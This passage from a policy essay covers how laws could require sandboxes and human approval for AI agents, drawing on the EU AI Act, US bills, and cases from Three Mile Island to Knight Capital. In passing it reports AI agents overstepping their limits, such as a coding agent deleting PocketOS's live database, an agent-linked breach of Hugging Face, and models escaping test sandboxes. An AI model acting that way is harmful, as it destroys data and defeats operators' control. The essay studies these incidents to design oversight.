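A legislature can reduce this problem by requiring a result and leaving the method open. The law might require that an agent cannot reach systems outside its task, and that the operator retests this whenever it changes the model or its permissions. Tech Policy Press' *What AI policy can learn from cyber* offers cybersecurity as a model because practitioners in that field designed for uncertainty and wrote best practices that could be adapted. The drawback is that someone has to keep the tests up to date, because an outdated test can create false confidence in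 a new model.

#### Agents on private machines

Anyone with a suitable computer can download an openly available model and harness and run an agent at home. No regulator could inspect all these computers, and few people would want a government to try. Octopus Deploy notes that each developer is responsible for their own local agent, which often uses a haphazard mix of tools and personal credentials.

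A sandbox law therefore cannot cover every agent, but it can place duties on businesses that are easier to find. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers, says that an intervention is likely to work better the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. Companies that distribute harnesses could ship them with a sandbox switched on. Cloud providers could issue narrow credentials by default, which would have protected PocketOS regardless of how its agent was configured. A determined user could still switch off the sandbox, so this approach protects against careless users much more than against malicious ones.

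A sandbox law could also miss powerful agents used inside the companies that build them. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. Inspecting AI developers is much more realistic than inspecting home users because there are far fewer of them.

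### Liability, insurance and voluntary standards

If the main problem is that operators do not pay for the harm they cause, the most direct remedy is to make them pay. A company that expects to compensate every victim will buy isolation whenever it costs less than the harm it prevents. In the earlier example, a company liable for the whole $100,000 would have good reason to spend the $40,000. The government would not have to decide which sandbox is best, and companies could use what they know about their own systems.

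Existing law already gives governments some authority over AI companies. President Trump has argued that this authority, both criminal and regulatory, is enough and that new restrictions could benefit China, according to MeriTalk. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has subpoenaed OpenAI over its incidents and told ITWeb that developers who fail to prevent cyber attacks "can and should be held legally accountable". But he has also joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in asking Congress for new rules, which suggests he does not consider existing law sufficient.

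Victims can struggle to prove negligence because they usually have to show both that the defendant was careless and that the harm was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American law, predicts that developers will argue that an agent's exact path to causing an injury was too novel or obscure for anyone to foresee. It rejects this defence because it puts responsibility in the wrong place, but courts may not agree. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) write that many AI companies reveal too little about their safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims or establish liability after an accident. They propose detailed safety documentation, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare.

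Liability also fails when the operator cannot pay. A small company that causes $50 million of damage will go bankrupt long before it has compensated everyone, so liability gives it little reason to prevent damage it could not pay for. Compulsory insurance would help, since insurers could check for a sandbox and refuse coverage or charge more if there were none. But insurers set prices from past losses, and the public record contains only 30 incidents. Until they have better data, they might charge careful and careless operators almost the same, which would weaken the incentive to be careful. Mandatory incident reporting would give both insurers and the government more data. LawAI, a legal research institute, defends such reporting on the grounds that some industries can cause real harm to others, and that companies know far more than governments about AI and its risks.

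Voluntary standards are faster than legal requirements. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the Trump administration lacks the authority to force companies to submit advanced models for vetting, but that federal agencies already have the tools to offer a voluntary alternative. The paper is about testing models before release, though a similar scheme could test sandboxes. Companies could join within months, and the testers would learn what works before anyone wrote it into law.

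Competition is the main weakness of relying on companies to adopt sandboxes voluntarily. The companies that most need a sandbox standard are also among the least likely to volunteer for it. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a policy paper, criticises companies' own safety frameworks because they differ from one another, may weaken under competitive pressure, and lack any mechanism for verification or enforcement. Ten members of the House of Representatives from both parties drew a similar conclusion from the Hugging Face breach, writing in a letter quoted by MeriTalk that Congress could not rely on "clearly risky testing protocols and self-selected public reporting".

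The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is formally voluntary, but the European Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Sandbox rules could work the same way, with the law imposing a duty and a voluntary standard describing one accepted way to meet it. However, Gardhouse and colleagues warn that heavy industry involvement in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents.

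Liability and voluntary standards seem useful as additions to a sandbox rule but weak as replacements for it. They work best when the harm is moderate, the victim can identify the operator and the operator can pay. The case for a rule that applies before harm occurs is strongest when any of these conditions is not met.

### Three ways to write the duty

#### A prescribed technique

A legislature could specify how AI agents must be sandboxed. For example, a statute might require every agent that runs code to do so in a virtual machine, with all network connections blocked except those on an approved list. An inspector could compare an operator's system with the statute and find a violation before anyone was harmed, and a small company would know exactly what to buy.

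A rule that requires particular techniques makes it hard to act against an operator that has the required equipment but uses it badly. A virtual machine with a long list of approved destinations might satisfy the statute while barely restricting the agent. The rule could also penalise a safe operator for using a different method, such as a shared agent whose tools have strong protections of their own. The legislature could keep the rule current by letting an agency update the list of techniques. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from September 2026, might supply some of the material for those updates. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards, guidelines and best practices on agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

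#### A performance standard

A performance standard requires a result and lets the operator choose the method. For example, it could require that an agent cannot affect systems outside its assigned task, and that independent testers have tried and failed to make it do so. The regulator can then penalize an operator whose sandbox is documented but does not work, and does not have to amend the rule whenever the technology changes.

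Proving a violation is harder, since the regulator needs a credible test and the operator can dispute it. A pass shows only that the testers found no way out with the model and time they had. Testing is also expensive, which is one reason to limit the duty to large companies. According to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action, bipartisan House bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, a bipartisan House bill announced after the Hugging Face breach would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Companies of that size can afford good testers, but a similar threshold in a sandbox law would exempt most businesses that use agents.

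The drafters also have to decide who is responsible for the result. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. But Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not clearly require the organisations using those systems to implement the providers' oversight measures. A sandbox law with the same gap could allow operators to leave the providers' sandboxes switched off.

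The event that triggers enforcement matters as much as the standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, a developer would have to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this to include any model that breaks out of its test sandbox, though its author is not a lawyer. Anthropic's draft bill sets a much higher threshold for blocking a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law firm notes that no disclosed incident has caused damage on that scale. That threshold may make sense for banning a model, but it would be far too high for enforcing a sandbox rule, which is meant to catch small failures before they become large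 ones.

#### A presumption of fault

Under a presumption of fault, nobody has to use a sandbox. But if an agent causes harm while running outside one, the court assumes the operator was careless unless the operator proves otherwise. Normally the victim has to prove carelessness, often with evidence that only the operator has. Reversing the burden of proof gives operators a reason to use sandboxes and keep good records. The rule also covers agents on private machines without requiring inspections, because courts apply it only after someone has been harmed.

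This version would need few inspectors, but it would leave the victim to identify the agent's operator and show that the agent caused the harm. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because OpenAI came forward. An operator that stayed silent might never face a claim. Unless the statute said that the presumption covers foreseeability, operators could still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Courts would still have to decide what counts as a sandbox, though case by case.

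A general duty of care would be looser than any of these, because it requires reasonable precautions without listing them. A missing sandbox would be evidence against a company but would not settle the case. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have considered such a duty for AI companies, along with a power to block unsafe models.

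A legislature could combine these versions. It could require large developers and operators in critical sectors to meet a performance standard, since they can pay for testing and their failures would do the most damage. It could let smaller businesses comply by using techniques from a list that an agency keeps current, and apply the presumption of fault to everyone else. A company the size of PocketOS could then comply by buying a harness that uses the listed techniques and leaving its sandbox switched on.

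## What human in the loop means

A rule requiring human decisions needs a definition as much as a sandbox rule does, because people use "human in the loop" for quite different arrangements. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, uses the phrase in the strict sense, in which an action does not happen until a person approves it. In its example, a pilot lets an AI system identify a target, then decides whether to engage and explicitly authorises each stage. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide to trustworthy AI, requires only that a person be able to intervene in every decision. A supervisor who could have intervened but was away at the time would satisfy this looser definition.

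### Four ways to oversee one bank transfer

Suppose an agent handles a manufacturer's payments and proposes to send €48,000 to a supplier whose account number changed last week. The change could be routine, or a fraudster could have sent the new number.

With a human in the loop, the bank doesn't receive the order until a clerk approves the transfer. The clerk can phone the supplier before approving it. If the clerk is away, the payment waits.

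With a human on the loop, the agent sends the order itself, and a supervisor watches a live list of payments and has 30 minutes to cancel each one. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes people in this role as supervisors who intervene only when necessary. If the supervisor does nothing, the payment goes through, so the arrangement depends on the supervisor's attention. But a supervisor who has watched 10,000 correct payments has little reason to look closely at the next one. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes the researcher Mica Endsley as saying that the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over.

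With a human in command, the finance director sets the rules. Suppose the agent may pay approved suppliers up to €50,000 and must refer anything larger to a person. Nobody looks at this transfer, because it is under the limit. The director could add a rule that sends every payment to a recently changed account to a clerk, which would put a human back in the loop for this transfer. It would be sensible for most companies to combine the arrangements this way, using general rules to choose which cases a person sees.

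A fourth arrangement is review after the fact, such as an auditor checking some of last month's payments. The auditor cannot stop a fraudulent transfer, and the fraudster will probably have emptied the account by then. Review is therefore a poor safeguard against a single disastrous action, but it works better against errors that repeat. An auditor who checks a random 5% of payments has a 5% chance of seeing one particular fraud, but about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64).

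### When approval is a real decision

An approval step adds a real decision only if the approver understands the case, has time to consider it, may refuse, and can stop the action. If any of these conditions fails, the approval shows little more than that someone was present.

A clerk who approves 400 payment requests in an eight-hour day without breaks has 72 seconds for each. That might be enough time to compare an invoice with an order, but not to phone the supplier about a changed account number as well. If his screen shows only a name, an amount and the agent's own summary, he has no independent way to judge the request. He can refuse requests, but if each refusal takes ten minutes to write up, 20 refusals will take more than three hours while the queue grows.

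He can stop the action, because no money moves without his approval, but this is the only condition he clearly meets. It is also the easiest one for an inspector to check. His arrangement would satisfy a law that required only that the software block unapproved payments.

The company could improve his oversight by sending him fewer requests. If fixed rules cleared 380 routine payments and he saw only the other 20, he would have 24 minutes for each. But those 380 payments would no longer have a human in the loop, so the company would need good reasons to trust its rules.

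Suppose a manager signs the policy that lets the agent pay up to €50,000, but never sees the individual payments. She has made a decision only about the policy. She may have studied it for weeks, she could have refused to sign it, and she can withdraw it at any time. Her decision is probably better than any the clerk makes. But she doesn't know that the €48,000 transfer exists, so she cannot consider or refuse it.

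She is a human in command, and the company would be misleading people if it called her the human in the loop for that transfer. An inspector could tell the two roles apart by asking who had the chance to refuse this payment before it went out. A well-chosen limit may still prevent more losses than a tired clerk reviewing each payment, so a legislature might reasonably prefer her role for routine payments, but it has to state which role it requires.

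### Catching errors and having someone answerable

"Human in the loop" also conflates two purposes. One is to catch errors before they do harm, and the other is to have someone answerable, so that a victim can get an explanation and a court knows whom to question. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) emphasises answerability. It argues that an institution that uses a model to help make an important decision must name the people who check the model's output and those who can overrule it, and must give the person affected a clear explanation and a way to contest the outcome.

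An arrangement can serve one purpose and fail the other. Software that blocks payments to recently changed accounts catches errors, but nobody can hold it responsible. The clerk with 400 requests is easy to hold responsible because the log records his name beside every payment, but he probably catches few errors.

The two purposes also require different people. To catch errors, a company needs reviewers who know the subject and see few enough cases to think about each one, and it should measure how many mistakes they find. To make someone answerable, it needs a person senior enough to change the system when it fails, and the clerk rarely is. A legislature that wants both should probably write two duties.

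### The moral crumple zone

A law that makes the approver answerable without giving them real control risks treating them unjustly. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human can take the blame for a system they could hardly control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the damage, which protects the technology's reputation.

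One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she points out that the information in the control room was false. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but had kept the reactor running.

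Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they put the plane into a stall they failed to correct. The plane crashed four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots.

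The certification standards that Elish cites make this outcome more likely. Under them, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. An AI law could easily repeat this mistake. If regulators treated an agent as safe whenever a person approved its actions, any bad payment that a clerk approved would count as the clerk's failure rather than the agent's.

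Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could hardly have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and that investigators had spent months studying the causes before the accidents became public. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when they seem to have had a chance to intervene. An "approve" button makes it look as if the person had that chance, even if they had only 72 seconds.

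Elish's argument is limited to public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and does not address legal liability. A few famous accidents cannot show how often the pattern occurs. She does not oppose automation, which she credits with making air travel much safer. Because some operators are careless, a statute could keep the company liable for whatever its reviewers approve but also permit penalties against an individual reviewer who had the information, time and authority to refuse.

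### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act gives the fullest legal definition of human oversight. It covers only high-risk systems, which Gardhouse and colleagues explain are either products and safety components that fall under certain EU product laws, or systems for use in eight listed areas, such as justice and education. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs.

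Paragraph 1 requires the provider to build the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The requirement depends largely on what "effectively" means, and nobody has settled that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining clear standards for effective oversight as a continuing challenge, and says that testing for compliance is likely to be complex.

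The aim in paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the intended use and in any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. This aim corresponds to catching errors. The paragraph does not mention answerability or purely financial losses, such as a payment to a fraudster.

Paragraph 3 requires measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider can therefore leave much of the work to the deployer.

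Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the system's output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
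- (e) intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities match three of the four conditions for a real decision. Points (a) and (c) concern understanding, (d) concerns refusal and (e) concerns stopping the action. The list omits the fourth condition, time, so the clerk with 400 requests could formally have all five abilities but too little time to use them.

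Point (b) is unusual because it concerns the overseer's state of mind. A provider can display a warning about automation bias, but it would be hard to prove that the overseer stayed aware of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal article, discusses how difficult this requirement is to enforce. It also criticises the Act's focus on providers, because the causes of the bias include both the system's design and the context in which people use it. The provider has little influence over that context. For example, the deployer sets the clerk's quota.

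Paragraph 5 is the only one that requires a human to approve an action before it happens. It covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

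For every other high-risk system, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve anything. A person on the loop with a working stop button could be enough to comply. Article 14 is therefore a weaker precedent for mandatory approval than it may first appear.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A regulator could read "support" to include enough time, though the article does not state this. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who is answerable, but not whether that person could catch an error.

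Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, which makes later review possible. If the system makes or assists decisions about people in one of the listed areas, the deployer must tell those people, which gives them some chance to ask who is responsible. Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

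The deployer must follow the provider's instructions but may organise its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures. This freedom is reasonable, since a provider cannot know how every customer works, but it also makes the quality of oversight depend heavily on decisions the provider never sees.

### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by EU product laws. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

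Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider can keep selling new units of the same system as long as its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how the exemption would work for agents, whose developers often replace the underlying model every few months. Most agents will lose the exemption quickly if a new model counts as a significant change, but otherwise an agent could become far more capable and remain exempt.

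The European Union also relaxed a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement that overseers have the necessary competence and training remains in Article 26.

### An agent that takes many steps

Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even after these dates. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. IAPP says uses such as ranking job applicants, routing insurance claims and assessing creditworthiness need a closer legal look. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, and neither is a coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

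Article 14 also fits agents awkwardly where it does apply. Its language suits a system that gives a person an output, such as a credit score, and then waits. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that an agent can complete several steps and change an external system before anyone reviews the result. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people.

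The €48,000 transfer could go wrong even with a human in the loop. Suppose the agent reads a forged email, updates the supplier's account number in the company's records, matches an invoice to the supplier and then asks the clerk to approve the payment. The clerk compares the account number with the records and finds that they agree, because the agent has already changed the records. He can refuse the payment, but he sees nothing on his screen that gives him a reason to.

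Approving every step is unrealistic. If each of the 400 payments took 12 steps, the clerk would get 4,800 requests a day and have six seconds for each. It would be better to require approval only for the few steps that are hard to reverse or that later checks rely on, which here means the change to the account number.

The power to "reverse" an output has a similar weakness. An overseer can reverse a credit score before anyone acts on it, but may be unable to recover a payment or a deleted database. The stop button suits agents better because it applies to the whole task. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database might leave the database in a worse state than if it had finished. The "safe state" requirement therefore matters, and a provider would have to design for it at each stage of the work.

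The 2026 regulation names "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the kinds of system an assessment body is qualified to check, which does not change what Article 14 requires. Because paragraph 3 of that article ties oversight to a system's level of autonomy, a regulator could still argue that people "effectively" oversee an agent only if they approve its irreversible actions in advance. Technical standards might settle the question, but they are delayed, which is one reason for the postponement.

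## Which sectors and actions are critical enough to need a human decision

Requiring a person to approve everything an agent does would make most agents useless, so a law has to specify which actions need approval. It can select by sector, covering everything agents do in fields such as energy or health. Or it can select by action, covering high-impact actions in any sector. An action is high-impact if its consequences are severe, hard to reverse or quick to spread. Official lists mostly start from sectors, but the action is usually a better guide to whether a person should decide.

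### Lists of critical sectors

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI and robots in critical infrastructure, takes its list of sectors from a 2022 EU directive. The 11 sectors are energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food.

The AI Act's high-risk list is narrower. Within infrastructure, it covers only the "safety components" of digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is a part whose failure could endanger health, safety or property. An agent that controls pressure in a gas network would probably qualify, but the gas company's billing agent would not.

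California's SB 833, which did not pass, combined a general test with a list of sectors. The test covers systems so vital that their incapacity, unintended use or destruction would be debilitating, as summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025). The bill's last version names 16 sectors, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* page. An earlier draft named six and left out water and health care, which suggests how much these lists depend on who writes them.

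In a commentary for SC Media, Travis Rosiek of the security company Rubrik argues that the US government should designate AI itself as critical infrastructure. He wants this to bring resources rather than heavy regulation. However, if a human-approval rule relied on a list of critical sectors that included AI, it could apply to nearly every agent and would no longer distinguish critical uses from others.

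Sector lists are easy to administer. A power company knows the list covers it, and it usually has a regulator already. But every critical sector includes a lot of routine work, and many companies outside these sectors can do serious damage.

### Two agents that test the definitions

Suppose one agent books rooms in a hospital and another can delete a clothing retailer's payment database. The official lists and the action test give quite different results for these two agents.

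| Test | Hospital agent | Retail agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU's 11 critical sectors | Yes, as health | No |
| EU AI Act's high-risk list | Probably not | Probably not |
| California's SB 833 | Possibly, if a state agency runs the hospital | No, because the retailer is private |
| Severity, reversibility and speed of the action | Usually low | High |

If the hospital agent puts two meetings in one room, someone notices and moves one. A person who had to approve every booking would do nearly all the work the agent was meant to save. But if the retail agent deletes the database, the shops may be unable to take payments or give refunds. The deletion takes seconds and may be permanent if the backups were stored in the same place. PocketOS, like the retailer, was not in an obviously critical sector.

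The action test is hard to apply because the same action can be trivial or dangerous depending on the circumstances. A booking can reserve a meeting room or give away the last intensive care bed. Deleting a test database is routine, and PocketOS's agent acted on the assumption that it was working in a test environment. The software that requests approval therefore has to check what the action will affect, not only the type of command.

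An agent can also do serious damage in small steps. If deleting a database requires approval but deleting a record does not, the agent could delete a million records one at a time. A good rule would limit the total as well as each action. Operators have an incentive to classify their own actions as low-impact. A legislature could reduce this problem by listing actions that count as high-impact unless the operator proves otherwise, such as deleting live data that has no separate copy, changing a safety setting or giving an agent more authority.

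The two definitions work best together. A regulator can use sectors to decide which operators to inspect regularly, and actions to decide what those operators' staff have to approve. The hospital's agent could then book meeting rooms without approval but would need it to reassign intensive care beds. The retailer would need approval for the deletion only if a general law covered high-impact actions outside the listed sectors, and PocketOS's experience is a fairly good argument for such a law.

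### The case in five premises

The argument for requiring a human decision has five premises:

1. Some errors are irreversible.
2. Agents make mistakes or exceed their instructions often enough to matter.
3. A competent person would catch enough of these errors.
4. Someone must be answerable for the result.
5. The delay costs less than the harm it avoids.

Only experiments can settle the third premise. The other four each face objections that argument can at least partly answer.

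#### Irreversible errors

An obvious objection to the first premise is that good engineering can make most digital actions reversible, often more cheaply than paying someone to approve them. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would have saved PocketOS's database without anyone having to approve the deletion. Rosiek of Rubrik argues similarly in SC Media that AI threats move faster than human oversight, so organisations should plan for recovery as well as prevention. Rubrik sells recovery software, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but it is reasonable.

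The law should probably let operators drop the approval step for any action they have made truly reversible. But backups can't undo a leak of medical records or a delay that makes a patient miss the months when treatment would have worked. Recovery also takes time. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers had already gone more than 30 hours without their records. Fewer actions cause irreversible harm than it first seems, but they include the most harmful ones.

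#### How often agents fail

Because the most alarming incidents happened in tests, a critic could reasonably ask for better evidence before paying thousands of people to approve things.

How much evidence one needs depends on the stakes. If an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $500 million accident, the expected loss is $5,000 each time an agent takes it, which would justify a lot of checking. If the worst outcome is a double-booked room, even an agent that fails once in 50 attempts may not need a reviewer. The second premise is therefore easy to defend for the actions that could do the most harm, but hard to extend to whole sectors.

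A good agent may make fewer mistakes than a person, but copies of the same agent share the same flaws. If 200 hospitals use one agent, all 200 could make the same mistake on the same morning, which 200 separate clerks would almost never do. Sharma and Pursiainen add that AI handles the kinds of variation found in its training data, whereas infrastructure crises are often unprecedented. Failures in electricity or digital networks also spread easily to other services. Their argument is theoretical and includes no measurements, but it is a good reason not to judge an agent only by its record on ordinary days.

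#### Someone answerable

A company remains answerable for what its agent does, whether or not an employee clicked "approve". Requiring the click may simply create a "moral crumple zone", in which the employee takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. This objection to requiring human approval for the sake of accountability is largely right. The need for accountability supports naming a senior person responsible for the agent, but it does not usually support requiring approval of each action.

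The exception is a decision against a particular person, such as refusing them medical treatment or firing a weapon at them. Many people believe that anyone facing such a decision is owed the judgment of a human who has considered their case and can give reasons. This argument does not depend on error rates, so making agents more accurate would not answer it. Others would rather have a correct decision from software than a mistaken one from a doctor. A legislature has to take a position on this moral disagreement.

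#### The cost of delay

The fifth premise can be put as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, *c* the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops, *H* the harm that such an action does, and *D* the average cost of reviewing and delaying an action. Approval is worth its cost when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *D*.

Suppose 1 in 100 room bookings is wrong, each error costs $40, and a reviewer catches half of them. Review then saves an average of 20 cents per booking (0.01 × 0.5 × $40), enough to pay for only a few seconds of the reviewer's time. Now suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to delete a database is a mistake that would cost $2 million. If the reviewer again catches half, review saves an average of $1,000 per request, so it's worthwhile even if an engineer spends an hour on each one. But if *c* is close to zero, review isn't worthwhile in either case, so much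 depends on the third premise.

Critics point out that delay can be dangerous. A person who takes two minutes to approve an emergency shutdown may make the accident worse. Reviewers also block some actions that would have been fine. Both harms belong in *D*. For some actions they are large enough to make the premise false, and those actions need other safeguards. However, regular involvement keeps staff in practice for when the software fails, a benefit that the inequality leaves out.

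### Power and industrial control

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the pumps in a waterworks or the turbines in a power station. The most detailed official advice on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cyber security agency, published it in December 2025 with other American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

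The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because a model can invent plausible but false information. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. They distinguish passive systems from active ones. If a passive system recommends replacing a bearing, staff can put the recommendation through their existing process for approving changes. An active system directly influences the equipment, so a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

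CISA suggests that active systems that change control logic (the rules by which equipment responds to its sensors) include points where a person has to intervene. For example, an agent might be allowed to adjust a boiler by two degrees but have to wait for an operator if a separate thermometer disagreed with the one it was using. CISA also recommends sending data out of the control network instead of giving an AI system standing access to the network. The agent can then study a turbine's readings but cannot send the turbine a command, so a person has to carry out any change it recommends.

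Some actions must happen too quickly for a person to approve them. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing electrical load within milliseconds to stop a failure from spreading. They recommend human approval for restoring service or reconfiguring a network after a fault, when an error could cause major harm and operators often have longer to think. People should also set the goals and make the hard trade-offs in a large crisis, such as which areas get power first.

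The American guidance is explicitly voluntary. The EU's AI Act will not require approval of each action in this field, even once its postponed duties apply. Official advice for the field is quite strict, but AI-specific law is weak or not yet in effect.

### Securities trading

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a software error that lasted about 45 minutes. Its system was conventional trading software, not an AI agent, but the case is a good illustration of what happens when automated systems act faster than people can respond.

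*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, traces the failure to a technician who missed one of eight servers when installing new code. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached it. The server kept sending trades to fill those orders long after they were full, because it no longer counted what it had already bought and sold. It made four million trades in 154 stocks.

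A person could not feasibly have approved each trade, because spending one second on each would have taken 46 days without a break. Approving the original customer orders would not have helped either, because all 212 were legitimate and the error came afterwards.

Senior staff were also watching and saw a huge position building up soon after the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had sent 97 automatic emails about the fault to a group of employees before trading began, and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the error to those as well.

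The account where the unwanted trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. At the average rate of those trades, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. With an automatic stop, Knight would probably have taken a minor loss instead of nearly going bankrupt.

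American law already required such a stop. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), known as the market access rule, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that give customers access. They must have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like errors or duplicates. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight Capital paid a $12 million fine for breaking the rule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

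Under this rule, a person decides what the limits should be and whether the controls are good enough. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. But a signature can be a weak safeguard. Knight's chief executive certified only that the company had "processes" to comply, and he did not notice the mistake. He was answerable, but his signature did not improve the controls.

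Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) reports that retail brokerages have begun to let AI agents trade on customers' behalf. Eight House Democrats wrote to the SEC in June to ask what protections exist, including whether it has required or recommended order-size limits or trade approval (Foster and Sherman, 2026). In its *GenAI* guidance, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, suggests only that firms consider where agents need a human in the loop.

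Approval is much more practical here than it was at Knight. If an agent proposes to put someone's retirement savings into a single stock, the customer will rarely lose much money by taking an hour to confirm. The broker's automatic limits can cover the thousands of small orders that nobody has time to read.

### Medical and insurance decisions

Sharma and Pursiainen recommend human approval by default in one field, health. That seems right for a change of treatment but excessive for the delivery robots they include in the same category. They write elsewhere that the right form of oversight depends on the task, which is the better principle.

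Doctors may have weeks to choose a treatment but only seconds to respond to bleeding during surgery. Insurance decisions are easier to regulate because they have fixed deadlines. In California, an insurer generally has five business days to decide on a doctor's request for a treatment that needs its permission, or 72 hours if the case is urgent, which is plenty of time for a person to read the file.

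California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI to help review requests for care, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may judge medical necessity, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The software also may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

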